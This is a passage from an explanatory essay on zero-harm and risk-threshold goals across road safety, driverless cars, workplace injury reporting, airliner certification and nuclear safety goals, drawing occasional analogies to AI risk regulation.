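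Philosophers have defended Vision Zero's goal. In *Vision Zero – Is it irrational?*, Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007) argue that people set goals to guide and motivate action, so a goal can be rational if it helps them get closer to it, even if they never fully reach it. On this view, a good goal should be precise enough to direct people, motivate them, be possible to approach, and let them measure their progress.

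Vision Zero does well on most of these tests. Deaths are easy to count, and Sweden's have fallen from 541 to 203. The effect on motivation is harder to judge. An ambitious goal might inspire engineers, or they might stop taking it seriously after missing it every year. Swedish officials also set interim targets, such as 133 deaths by 2030, which suggests that they do not rely on the goal of zero alone to motivate people. Nobody has run an experiment in which some countries aim for zero and others for a higher number, but the comparison with Great Britain suggests that any advantage from aiming for zero is modest.

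The philosophers' reply also leaves Elvik's question about money open, because a minister who accepts that fewer deaths are better must still decide whether the next €100 million should go to roads or hospitals. His objection defeats Vision Zero if it is a spending rule that puts road deaths ahead of everything else, but Sweden has never followed such a rule. It still allows 80 km/h on some undivided roads and still compares the costs and benefits of road projects. The objection does not defeat Vision Zero as a goal for road design, and the goal may even lower the cost of saving a life. The cable barriers gave Swedish drivers much of the protection of a motorway for a small fraction of the price. A planner who accepted head-on deaths on rural roads as the efficient outcome would have had less reason to look for such barriers.

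### Driverless cars and the human benchmark

Vision Zero moved much of the responsibility for crashes from drivers to designers. Driverless cars complete that shift because they have no driver to blame. They are also AI systems that can kill people, and governments have allowed them on public roads by comparing them with human drivers rather than requiring zero deaths.

It is hard to test whether driverless cars are as safe as human drivers because fatal crashes are rare per mile driven. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock (2016), used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse than human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover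 that distance. To show that the cars were 20% safer, the same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before they put cars on sale.

A zero target would be far harder to verify. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year. To show that driverless cars could cover that distance with a 95% chance of no deaths, a developer would need to record more than 170 trillion miles without a death.

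Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, has since driven enough miles to allow comparisons of less severe crashes. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, studied 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death than the benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 39% to 99%, because there were few such crashes. Waymo's cars also had 92% fewer crashes in which a pedestrian was hurt.

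Even the bottom of the interval would be a substantial improvement. But Waymo employees carried out the study, and they had to estimate how many human crashes go unreported. The cars mostly drove in good weather and on city streets. The study also covers too few miles to compare deaths reliably, because human drivers would be expected to cause only about 0.6 deaths over that distance. Even over the 127 million miles that Waymo reported up to September 2025, the expected number was 1.4.

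A count of deaths "involving" a driverless car can mislead too. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into stopped traffic, including an empty Waymo, and a man in another vehicle died. Under a target of zero deaths in crashes involving a Waymo, this death would count against the company, although a careful driver in the Waymo's place could not have prevented it.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers it uses. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, and drunk drivers are involved in about 30% of American road deaths. Britain chose a stricter benchmark than the average driver, but did not require zero risk. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with the aim of making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act also requires a self-driving vehicle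 to travel with "an acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic offence.

Nobody keeps separate crash statistics for careful and competent drivers, so researchers have to model such a driver. Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2022) reconstructed 16 fatal crashes in Arizona and, in each, replaced one of the human drivers with a simulated person who was sober and never looked away from the road. This ideal driver avoided 10 of the crashes, and Waymo's software avoided 12. The difference is only two crashes, and it comes from the company's own simulation.

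There is a strong argument for the human benchmark over zero. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), another RAND study, compared releasing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are nearly perfect. In most of its scenarios, early release saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades, because human drivers kept causing deaths during the wait. The argument depends on the machine replacing an activity that is already deadly. It also applies to a medical AI that replaces error-prone diagnosis, but it is much weaker for an AI agent that breaks into another company's network, because there was no comparable human toll for the agent to reduce.

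An average can also hide a fault that a careful driver would not have. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because they sometimes drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Every car in Waymo's fleet ran the same software, so the fault was not limited to one bad driver. The company could send a correction to all the cars at once, but Austin's school district reported further violations after the first update.

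## Workplaces: zero-accident targets and what they do to reporting

Many employers in construction, mining and heavy industry aim for zero accidents. British building contractors advertise the goal on their site fences as "Zero Harm", "Mission Zero" or "Target Zero", as Sherratt describes in *Exploring 'Zero Target' safety programmes in the UK construction industry* (2014). Swedish road planners use zero as a design goal, but companies often use it to judge managers and contractors. Anyone who could lose money or work over an injury then has a reason to keep it out of the records.

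### From a goal to a score

The usual score in the United States is the total recordable incident rate. OSHA, the regulator that lost the benzene case, requires most employers to record any work injury or illness that needs more than first aid, or that causes unconsciousness, time off, restricted duties or a transfer to another job. The rate scales the number of cases to 200,000 hours, roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year:

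rate = recordable cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

A company with three cases in 350,000 hours has a rate of 1.71.

Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, describe how companies use the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) to compare business units, evaluate managers and choose contractors. A high rate can also raise a company's insurance premiums, and some clients and employers pay bonuses for a low rate or for a period with no recordable cases.

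A cut that needs four stitches adds as much to the injury rate as a death does, and a falling steel beam that just misses a worker doesn't affect the rate at all.

### How much of the rate is luck

Suppose a company with 100 full-time employees has an underlying average of one recordable case a year. If cases are independent, it has a 37% chance of a year with none, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. A manager who changes nothing will earn a bonus for zero cases in some years and miss it in others. A division with 1,000 employees and the same underlying rate per employee has only a 0.005% chance of a year with none, so the bonus favours small teams even when they are no safer.

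Hallowell and colleagues, a group of four academics and senior managers from ten construction companies, calculate how imprecise a case rate is when it comes from a short record. After one case in 200,000 hours, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.18 to 5.66 cases per 200,000 hours. They also compare a company that had seven cases in 980,000 hours with a larger one that had 24 cases in 6 million. The difference between their rates, 1.4 and 0.8, is small enough to be chance, though a client might well hire the second company because of it. To report a rate of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place, a company would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 full-time employees for a year.

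They also conclude from the ten companies' records that recordable injuries are "almost entirely random" and have no discernible association with deaths. Safety work can still lower the average number of injuries if their timing is random, just as loading a die changes how often a six comes up without making any one roll predictable. The second conclusion doesn't rule out a real but modest association, which would be hard to detect because deaths are so rare.

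The reported size of the dataset is also probably an error. Hallowell and colleagues describe the dataset as more than 3 trillion hours of work over 17 years, which would mean roughly 90 million full-time workers a year across ten companies. That is more than ten times the number of people who work in American construction. The confidence intervals do not depend on this figure, but the conclusion about deaths depends on how much data there was.

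### Injuries that stay off the record

Employers fail to report many injuries even without a zero target. A hospital study in Liverpool found that employers had reported only 30% of the injuries that British law required them to report, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). At that rate, a company with ten reportable injuries could report three and appear 70% safer than it is, a reduction few safety programmes could achieve by preventing accidents.

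Bonuses can make this worse. In the mid-2000s, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, paid a contractor safety bonuses for low injury rates at its nuclear plants. The contractor's safety manager hid more than 80 injuries, including broken bones and torn ligaments, and the company collected over $2.5 million in bonuses. In 2013 a federal court sentenced him to six and a half years in prison for fraud. This is an extreme case. It is much harder to catch a supervisor who persuades a worker to make do with a bandage, or who finds an injured worker a desk job so that no lost time is recorded.

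Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and a leading critic of zero targets, argues that they suppress reports more generally. A zero target sets an outcome without specifying what managers should change on the site, and the quickest way to meet it may be to record fewer injuries. Any injury means the whole site misses the target, so workers who get hurt feel ashamed and their colleagues may resent them. As reports decline, managers lose the information they need to find hazards, and they conclude from the improving figures that few hazards remain. If Dekker is right, a zero target could make a fatal accident more likely while the recorded injury rate falls.

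### Do companies with zero policies have fewer accidents?

The best-known research in favour of aiming for zero accidents comes from Gerard Zwetsloot, a Dutch safety researcher, and his co-authors. In a 2013 discussion paper, they argued for studying what they call the zero accident vision, the ambition to prevent all accidents. *Zero Accident Vision based strategies in organisations* (Zwetsloot, Kines and colleagues, 2017) still described it as a promising approach that safety researchers had largely neglected.

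Zwetsloot, Kines and colleagues (2017) studied how companies put the Zero Accident Vision into practice. For *The importance of commitment, communication, culture and learning*, they surveyed 8,819 managers and workers at 27 companies in seven European countries and held interviews and workshops. All 27 companies scored very high on commitment to the vision, according to *The success factors for the implementation of the Zero Accident Vision*, a summary by DGUV, the German accident insurers' association.

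All of these companies had already adopted the vision, however, so there was no comparison group. The vision may have made people more committed to safety, or companies with committed staff may have been more likely to adopt it. The survey also measured what people thought about safety at their company rather than how many of them got hurt. The survey is good evidence that a zero goal can coexist with open discussion of safety, and therefore that Dekker's spiral is not inevitable.

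Sherratt and Dainty (2017), in *UK construction safety*, compared accidents at large British contractors with and without a zero policy. They used the websites of 20 of the largest contractors to decide which had one, and counted deaths and major injuries in official data for the four years to 2014–15. Neucom, an accident-investigation firm, gives the results in its critique, *Observations on Zero Harm, and the Management of Health & Safety* (2020).

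| | Nine contractors with a zero policy | Eleven without |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 4 | 0 |
| Major injuries | 214 | 135 |
| Deaths and major injuries per £1 billion of turnover | 7 | 6 |

Sherratt and Dainty call this a possible "zero paradox" and advise caution. The gap could easily be chance. On these figures, the 95% confidence interval for the zero group's rate runs from about 6% below the other group's to about 45% above it. All four deaths were in the zero group, but the rates imply that this group did about 58% of the work by value. If every pound of turnover carried the same risk of a death, all four would occur in the zero group 11% of the time.

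Turnover is also a poor substitute for hours worked, because a contractor that builds expensive offices may need fewer workers per pound of turnover than one that digs tunnels. The comparison also relies on employers' reports, so under-reporting could bias it in either direction. If zero policies discouraged reporting, the zero group's real accident rate was even higher than its reported rate.

Neucom's main objection is that a slogan on a website does not show how a company runs its sites. Neucom believes the zero group included Laing O'Rourke, a large contractor where three workers died between November 2013 and October 2014. A government inspector said one of the deaths "could easily have been prevented" if managers had acted on earlier warnings. Neucom argues that Laing O'Rourke did not practise the zero harm it professed and belongs in the other group, which would leave one death in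 the zero group and three in the other.

It is fair to ask whether a company carried out its policy, but Neucom reclassified the company after seeing the deaths and did not check the other 19 in the same way. If every company with bad accidents is treated as never having truly adopted a zero target, no accident record could be evidence against the target.

Critics of zero targets also cite Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998), *Accidents and Fatal Accidents*, which found that years with fewer reported accidents in Finnish construction tended to have more deaths. Dekker quotes a strong correlation of −0.82. One explanation is that when people hid small accidents, nobody fixed the hazards that later killed someone. But the correlation comes from national figures for about fifteen years, and two series that drift in opposite directions will correlate strongly whatever the cause. Deaths might have fallen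 because equipment improved, while reported accidents rose because insurance claims became easier. The study also did not compare employers with and without zero targets. Neucom points out that the pattern does not appear in Sherratt and Dainty's data, where the group with more deaths also had more major injuries.

Neither side has strong evidence about whether a zero policy prevents serious accidents. A large effect in either direction would probably have shown up in a comparison like Sherratt and Dainty's, unless differences between the companies hid it.

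### Texas City

Preventing small injuries may not prevent major ones, though managers often assume it does. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance official who estimated in 1931 that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. If all of these share the same causes, a falling injury rate suggests that disasters are becoming less likely too. An academic quoted in Construction Management's *Is it time to embrace ‘Safety Differently’?* says that cuts and deaths have different causes. Laing O'Rourke's safety director said that the projects where its workers died had been "performing well on safety".

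BP's oil refinery at Texas City, Texas, had a low injury rate by the industry's standards. On 23 March 2005, operators were restarting a unit that made ingredients for petrol. They pumped liquid into a tall tower for about three hours without letting any out, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling and a high-level alarm failed to sound. The tower overflowed into a drum with an open chimney. Liquid spilled from the chimney and formed a cloud of flammable vapour, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The dead were all contractors who had been working in or near temporary trailers close to the unit. Some had just come back from a lunch to celebrate a month without an injury that kept anyone off work.

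Two investigations explained why the injury rate had given no warning. BP commissioned the first from a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, carried out the second. Both reported in 2007 and distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety covers falls, cuts and similar injuries to individual workers, which happen often enough for a company to track their rate. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment. Handrails and gloves help prevent injuries to individual workers but don't stop a tower from overflowing.

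The Baker panel found that BP had mainly used injury rates to measure process safety at its American refineries, and that this had badly distorted the company's view of the risk. The Chemical Safety Board reached a similar conclusion about Texas City. It also found that the refinery's bonus scheme gave far more weight to cost than to safety, and measured safety by the recordable injury rate.

There were better warnings than the injury rate. Operators had let the liquid in the tower rise too high during most of its start-ups in the previous five years, and the same drum had released flammable vapour several times since 1994. A release that hurts nobody is not a recordable case, so these events could leave the injury rate unchanged. Three workers had died at the refinery in 2004, but each death counted the same in the rate as a cut that needed stitches. Consultants who interviewed the staff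 shortly before the explosion found that many feared being killed at work. The site's safety plan for 2005 listed a death there within 12 to 18 months as a risk.

A record free of explosions would have proved little either, since a refinery with a 2% chance of an explosion each year has an 82% chance of going ten years without one. Its managers might see dozens of minor injuries in a year, enough to spot a trend, but only in a different kind of accident. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it treated a fall in minor chatbot errors as evidence that its agents were unlikely to cause a disaster.

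Even a complete and honest count of injuries would not have revealed the danger at Texas City, so the accident is not evidence that BP's injury figures were false. Better reporting would have helped only if it had included near misses, such as overfilling the tower, and if managers had acted on them.

### Is the goal or the bonus to blame?

Defenders of zero can accept nearly all of this and still keep the goal. *Vision Zero*, an article about workplaces by Zwetsloot, Leka and Kines, describes the goal as "a process - rather than a target". On their account, a company that believes every accident is preventable should want to hear about all of them, because each one shows where prevention failed. A manager who hides an injury to protect a bonus is working against the goal. Swedish road policy fits this defence well, because the police and hospitals record the deaths and no road engineer loses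 a bonus when the total goes up.

Most of the underreporting seems to come from the bonus rather than the target of zero. The safety manager at the Tennessee nuclear plants would have had much the same motive to underreport injuries if the contract had required a rate below 2 instead of zero. American regulators also focus on the incentive. OSHA's 2018 guidance lets employers give prizes for injury-free periods as long as they take adequate steps to make sure workers still feel free to report injuries.

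Still, zero is an especially bad number to attach a bonus to. A team allowed up to three injuries can report the first three and keep its bonus, but if the limit is zero, the first report loses the whole bonus, so the pressure not to report is strongest while the team's record is clean. The slogan may also do some harm without a bonus. Sherratt found that zero programmes may inspire some workers but leave others detached, because they think the goal is unattainable in a dangerous industry. None of the studies above compares companies that share a zero goal but differ in whether they pay bonuses for meeting it, so nobody knows how much of the harm would remain without the bonuses.

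Employers could avoid part of the problem by counting deaths, which are very hard to hide. But most companies have too few deaths to learn much from the count, and they would discover a hazard only after it had killed someone. Airlines have instead set up schemes that protect pilots who report their own mistakes.

A third option is to measure precautions instead of injuries. ASSP's *Going Beyond TRIR to Measure and Improve Safety and Health Performance* (2026), a podcast episode from an American society of safety professionals, recommends high-energy control assessments. Inspectors look for hazards with enough energy to kill, such as a suspended load or a deep trench, and check whether each has a safeguard that works even if someone makes a mistake. Tingvall and Haworth similarly designed roads around the force a body can survive. A site can score badly before anyone gets hurt, and an inspector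 can see a missing barrier whether or not workers report it. The method depends on inspectors recognising the hazard, and a company that paid managers for high scores would give them a reason to choose lenient inspectors.

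## Airliners: one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators have to judge an airliner's design before it carries passengers, when it has no accident record to examine. In the United States and Europe, the manufacturer must show that any system failure that could cause a catastrophe is "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The United Nations' aviation agency also has a target of zero deaths in commercial flying from 2030 onwards.

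### What the rule requires

A manufacturer starts by listing how each system could fail and what would happen to the aircraft. Engineers call each outcome a failure condition. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sorts failure conditions by severity and requires the more severe ones to be less likely. Its current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives these limits.

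| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

These numbers are guidance and do not appear in the legal definitions. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised the regulation, which defines an extremely improbable failure condition as one that nobody expects to occur in the entire working life of all aircraft of that type. The limits are also approximate, so the FAA may accept a calculated figure of three in a billion. But a figure below one in a billion is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

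The regulation also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. If a valve's failure would bring down the aircraft, the manufacturer can't win approval by calculating that the valve will fail once in 10 billion hours. The FAA makes exceptions only for failures that any experienced engineer would agree could not realistically happen, and it does not let manufacturers use probabilities to make that case. Like the Delaney Clause, this requirement removes the regulator's discretion to accept a small risk. It covers aircraft systems, while other rules deal with hazards such as a bursting engine rotor.

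In 2024 the FAA also tightened the rule on hidden failures. If a main system fails once in 100 million hours and its backup is broken, undetected, a tenth of the time, the chance of losing both is one in a billion per hour. That meets the numerical limit, but on one flight in ten, failure of the main system alone would be catastrophic. Where two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the FAA now limits the combined probability of the hidden failures to one in 1,000. The manufacturer must also show that further protection is impractical.

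### Where the billion came from

British regulators worked out the figure in the 1960s while certifying Concorde. According to the FAA, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted system failures to cause no more than one severe accident in 10 million flight hours.

Adding up the probabilities of every possible catastrophe proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an airliner had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

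1 in 1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

The FAA adopted the figure in 1982 and has kept it because the agency considers the resulting safety record acceptable. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same limit for airliners and plans to apply it to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

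The assumption of 100 failure conditions greatly affects the expected number of catastrophes. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour has about a 10% chance of happening at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, or roughly 100 million flight hours in total. If the aircraft had 100 such failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, the fleet would suffer ten catastrophes on average over that period. Engineers should then expect some of these failures, even though they could truthfully say that they did not expect any particular one. In practice, many failure conditions are probably much rarer than the limit allows.

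### Why nobody can test for it

A billion hours is about 114,000 years. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system met the limit. The world's airlines make about 40 million flights a year. If the average flight lasts two hours, the airlines would need almost 40 years to accumulate three billion hours, even if every aircraft carried the system.

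For parts that wear out, engineers can avoid most of this testing. They can feasibly test a pump for long enough to measure its failure rate. If each of two pumps fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But software fails because of mistakes in its design, not wear, and two computers running the same program contain the same mistakes.

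In 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined possible ways round this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Running ten copies at once until the first failure would take 114,155 years on average, and running 10,000 copies would still take 114 years.

Statisticians could also extrapolate from how much a program improves as developers test and fix it. In the experimental data that Butler and Finelli used, removing bugs from one program cut its failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

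Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first, leaving the rare ones. When testers ran one military-style command and control system for nearly 12 times as long, the average interval between failures grew less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which would again take testers a long time to find.

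They also calculate what a clean test tells an observer who has no other evidence about a program. If it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting a million. An observer can be more confident only with other good reasons to trust the program, and those reasons need evidence too.

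Another approach is to have separate teams write different versions of a program and let the computers follow the majority. Suppose three versions each run once a second and each gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. Butler and Finelli calculate that the majority will be wrong about once in 90 million hours if the versions fail independently, but could be wrong as often as about once in 100 hours if their failures coincide. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder to handle, so different programmers get them wrong. Using separate versions still improves reliability, but nobody can prove by testing that the improvement is large enough.

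### What regulators accept instead

The FAA accepts that testing every state of a complex system may be impossible, so it relies partly on redundancy. It treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. Two computers that share a power supply may therefore count as one. Designers also physically separate a system from its backup, so that a fire or leak is less likely to disable both.

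For software, the FAA accepts a prescribed development process. Engineers write down what the program must do, trace each requirement to the code, and check the code against them. The industry standard, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software whose failure would be minor. The process does not produce a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because the available methods did not inspire confidence.

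Littlewood and Strigini objected to exempting software from numerical proof when regulators required it for other parts. They calculated that even if a development method has produced ten sufficiently reliable programs in ten attempts, the chance that the next one will fall short is still one in 12 if there is no other evidence. Experience with similar products helps, but nobody has a reliable way to measure how similar two programs are.

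Airliners have nevertheless done better than the critics feared. Butler and Finelli warned that major disasters were "almost certain to occur with increasing frequency" unless developers changed their methods. Airliners have since come to depend much more on software, yet the rate of fatal accidents per flight has fallen. This record suggests that combining careful development, redundancy and learning from experience in service works well for airliners, but it can't show in advance that a new design meets the limit.

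The FAA also accepts satisfactory service history as evidence for a new system that closely resembles one airlines already use. A new technology has no such history, so more depends on the manufacturer's assumptions. Boeing estimated that a lithium-ion battery on its 787 would release smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. It happened twice in January 2013, before the fleet had flown 52,000 hours, though nobody died. Boeing's estimate was plainly wrong. If it had been right, the chance of two such events that soon would have been about one in 74,000.

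### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down in those conditions. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle of its nose to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. A single faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down when it wasn't high.

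Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The ban on catastrophic single failures therefore did not apply, and MCAS could depend on one sensor. Boeing based the classification on the assumption that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within a few seconds. It had tested pilots' reactions to the aircraft's movement, but without the other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off. Congressional investigators later found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had judged the result catastrophic.

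In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots, whose manuals did not mention MCAS, also faced a control column that shook to signal a stall and warnings about their speed and altitude. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

An FAA analysis that December estimated that the fault, if left unfixed, would cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, or roughly one every three years. The agency had reminded pilots of the emergency procedure, and it let airlines keep flying the aircraft while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people. Fewer than 400 of the expected 4,800 aircraft were in service by then, so the FAA's estimate implied only a percent or two chance of a second crash that soon. The estimate was probably too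 low. After the crash, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and the FAA did not let it return to service until November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not activate repeatedly.

MCAS largely did what its designers had specified, so checking the code against the specification would not have prevented the crashes. A stricter numerical limit would not necessarily have helped either, because Boeing had classified the failure as less severe than it was. If Boeing had classified it as catastrophic, the ban on single failures would have ruled out the design without any estimate of how often sensors break.

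The rule is still weak where it depends on pilots. The FAA considers it infeasible to quantify pilots' errors. If pilots can recognise a warning and the response does not overload them, a manufacturer may treat the correct response as certain. Following a law Congress passed after the crashes, the current guidance puts more emphasis on documenting how quickly pilots must respond. Manufacturers should consult pilots and specialists in human behaviour, and consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all.

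### Zero deaths by 2030

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, calls its goal of zero fatalities in commercial operations by 2030 and beyond "aspirational". Like Vision Zero, the goal is not a legal prohibition.

In early 2025, the airlines' association IATA reported seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, with 244 deaths on board. More people died in 2025, when the three deadliest airliner accidents alone killed 353 people on board: 241 on an Air India flight in Ahmedabad, 64 on an American Airlines regional flight that collided with an army helicopter over Washington, and 48 on a Russian turboprop. The Ahmedabad crash also killed 19 people on the ground, and the Washington collision killed three in the helicopter.

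Airlines are therefore unlikely to get through 2030 without a death. At the 2024 rate of one fatal accident in 5.8 million flights, the chance of a year without a fatal accident would be about 0.1%. To raise that chance to 95%, the rate would have to fall by a factor of about 136, to one fatal accident in roughly 790 million flights.

The certification threshold would not be strict enough to achieve this even if every manufacturer met it. The 1960s calculation allowed aircraft systems to cause one severe accident in 10 million flight hours. Airlines now fly about 80 million hours a year, so at that rate aircraft systems would cause eight severe accidents a year, about as many as the fatal accidents from all causes in 2024. The FAA says its probability limits are not goals for the accident rate.

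Engineers still need the threshold to decide when a design has enough protection, because no amount of redundancy would bring the risk to zero. ICAO's goal gives regulators and airlines a reason to keep improving safety after an aircraft meets the threshold. It also covers causes of death that aircraft system certification mostly leaves out, such as the air traffic arrangements that allowed the Washington collision.

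### Reports without blame

Much of the improvement in air safety has come from what pilots and investigators learn after something goes wrong. In December 1974 a TWA flight approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

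In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up a confidential scheme for reporting such near misses. NASA receives the reports and removes the names before sharing them, so the FAA doesn't learn who made the mistake. If the FAA discovers a violation some other way, a pilot who reported it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. Pilots therefore have a reason to report mistakes rather than hide them, as workers might when a report could lose their site a safety bonus.

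Investigators work separately from the airlines and the regulator. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to apportion blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can criticise the FAA but can't fine a pilot or change a rule. People suing for damages can't use its accident reports as evidence. Police and prosecutors can still conduct their own inquiries. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

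Reporting works only if the reports are complete and somebody acts on them. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely with help from a third pilot in the cockpit. Their report left out important details, including that they had switched off the system that MCAS was using to push the nose down. Before the Washington collision, the authorities had more than enough data, but the FAA had not closed the helicopter route. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically 85 times.

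### Machine learning in the cockpit

Altman and others have proposed aviation as a model for AI safety, but aviation regulators are still working out how to certify AI in aircraft. The FAA's rule applies to airliner systems whatever technology they use, so a neural network whose failure could be catastrophic must meet the same limit as any other such system.

The accepted development process is hard to apply to such a network. Engineers can trace a line of ordinary code back to a written requirement, but a network's behaviour comes from a large set of numbers adjusted during training. Engineers cannot trace the value of any one of these numbers to a requirement.

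In a 2024 roadmap, the FAA distinguished systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use. The roadmap proposes starting with lower-risk applications and imposes no new requirements. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed specifications for machine learning in aviation, covering systems that assist people or work alongside them. Under EASA's earlier guidance, developers should define the conditions in which a system will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and check how well the system performs on data it was not trained on.

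None of these steps can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours. A manufacturer that wants to use a neural network today is more likely to get approval if the network's failure would not be catastrophic, for instance because a conventional system can detect and override dangerous commands.

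## Nuclear power: safety goals, tolerable risk and the accidents that happened

People who live near a nuclear power station bear a risk that most of them did not choose. In the 1980s American and British regulators both tried to state how much risk to allow, and neither chose zero. In *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then regulated nuclear sites, told the public that there was no such thing as "nil risk" and that even a remote danger "could just turn up".

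### The American safety goals

In 1954 the US Congress required nuclear plants to give the public "adequate protection" but left regulators to decide what that meant. For two decades regulators had no method for calculating the risk of a reactor accident. They imagined severe accidents and required barriers against them, without saying how much risk remained. In 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Two inquiries told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain its safety philosophy, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

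In 1986 the NRC adopted two goals. Nuclear power should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health, and its risk to society should be no worse than that of competing ways to generate electricity. The NRC then set two limits to show whether plants were meeting these goals:

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
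- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

Cancer kills about two in 1,000 Americans each year. In a town of 10,000 people near a reactor, that is about 20 deaths a year, and the NRC's limit would allow the reactor to add one more death every 50 years.

Checking a plant against these limits requires estimating how radiation would spread and whom it would reach, so engineers also calculate a simpler measure, the chance of core damage, in which the fuel overheats and may start to melt. The NRC's trial policy of 1983 set a limit of one large core melt in 10,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). The final policy dropped this limit, but in 1990 the NRC endorsed a core-damage figure of one in 10,000 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". It refused to make such figures a licensing requirement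 because the calculations were too uncertain.

The NRC uses the goals mainly to test its rules, not individual plants. It has since said that the 1986 policy "was not a regulation", and a plant that complies with the regulations normally counts as adequately safe. Before ordering an improvement at existing plants, the staff check whether it would substantially reduce the chance of core damage and whether the benefit justifies the cost. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar indirect role for risk thresholds in AI, where risk estimates are even less reliable.

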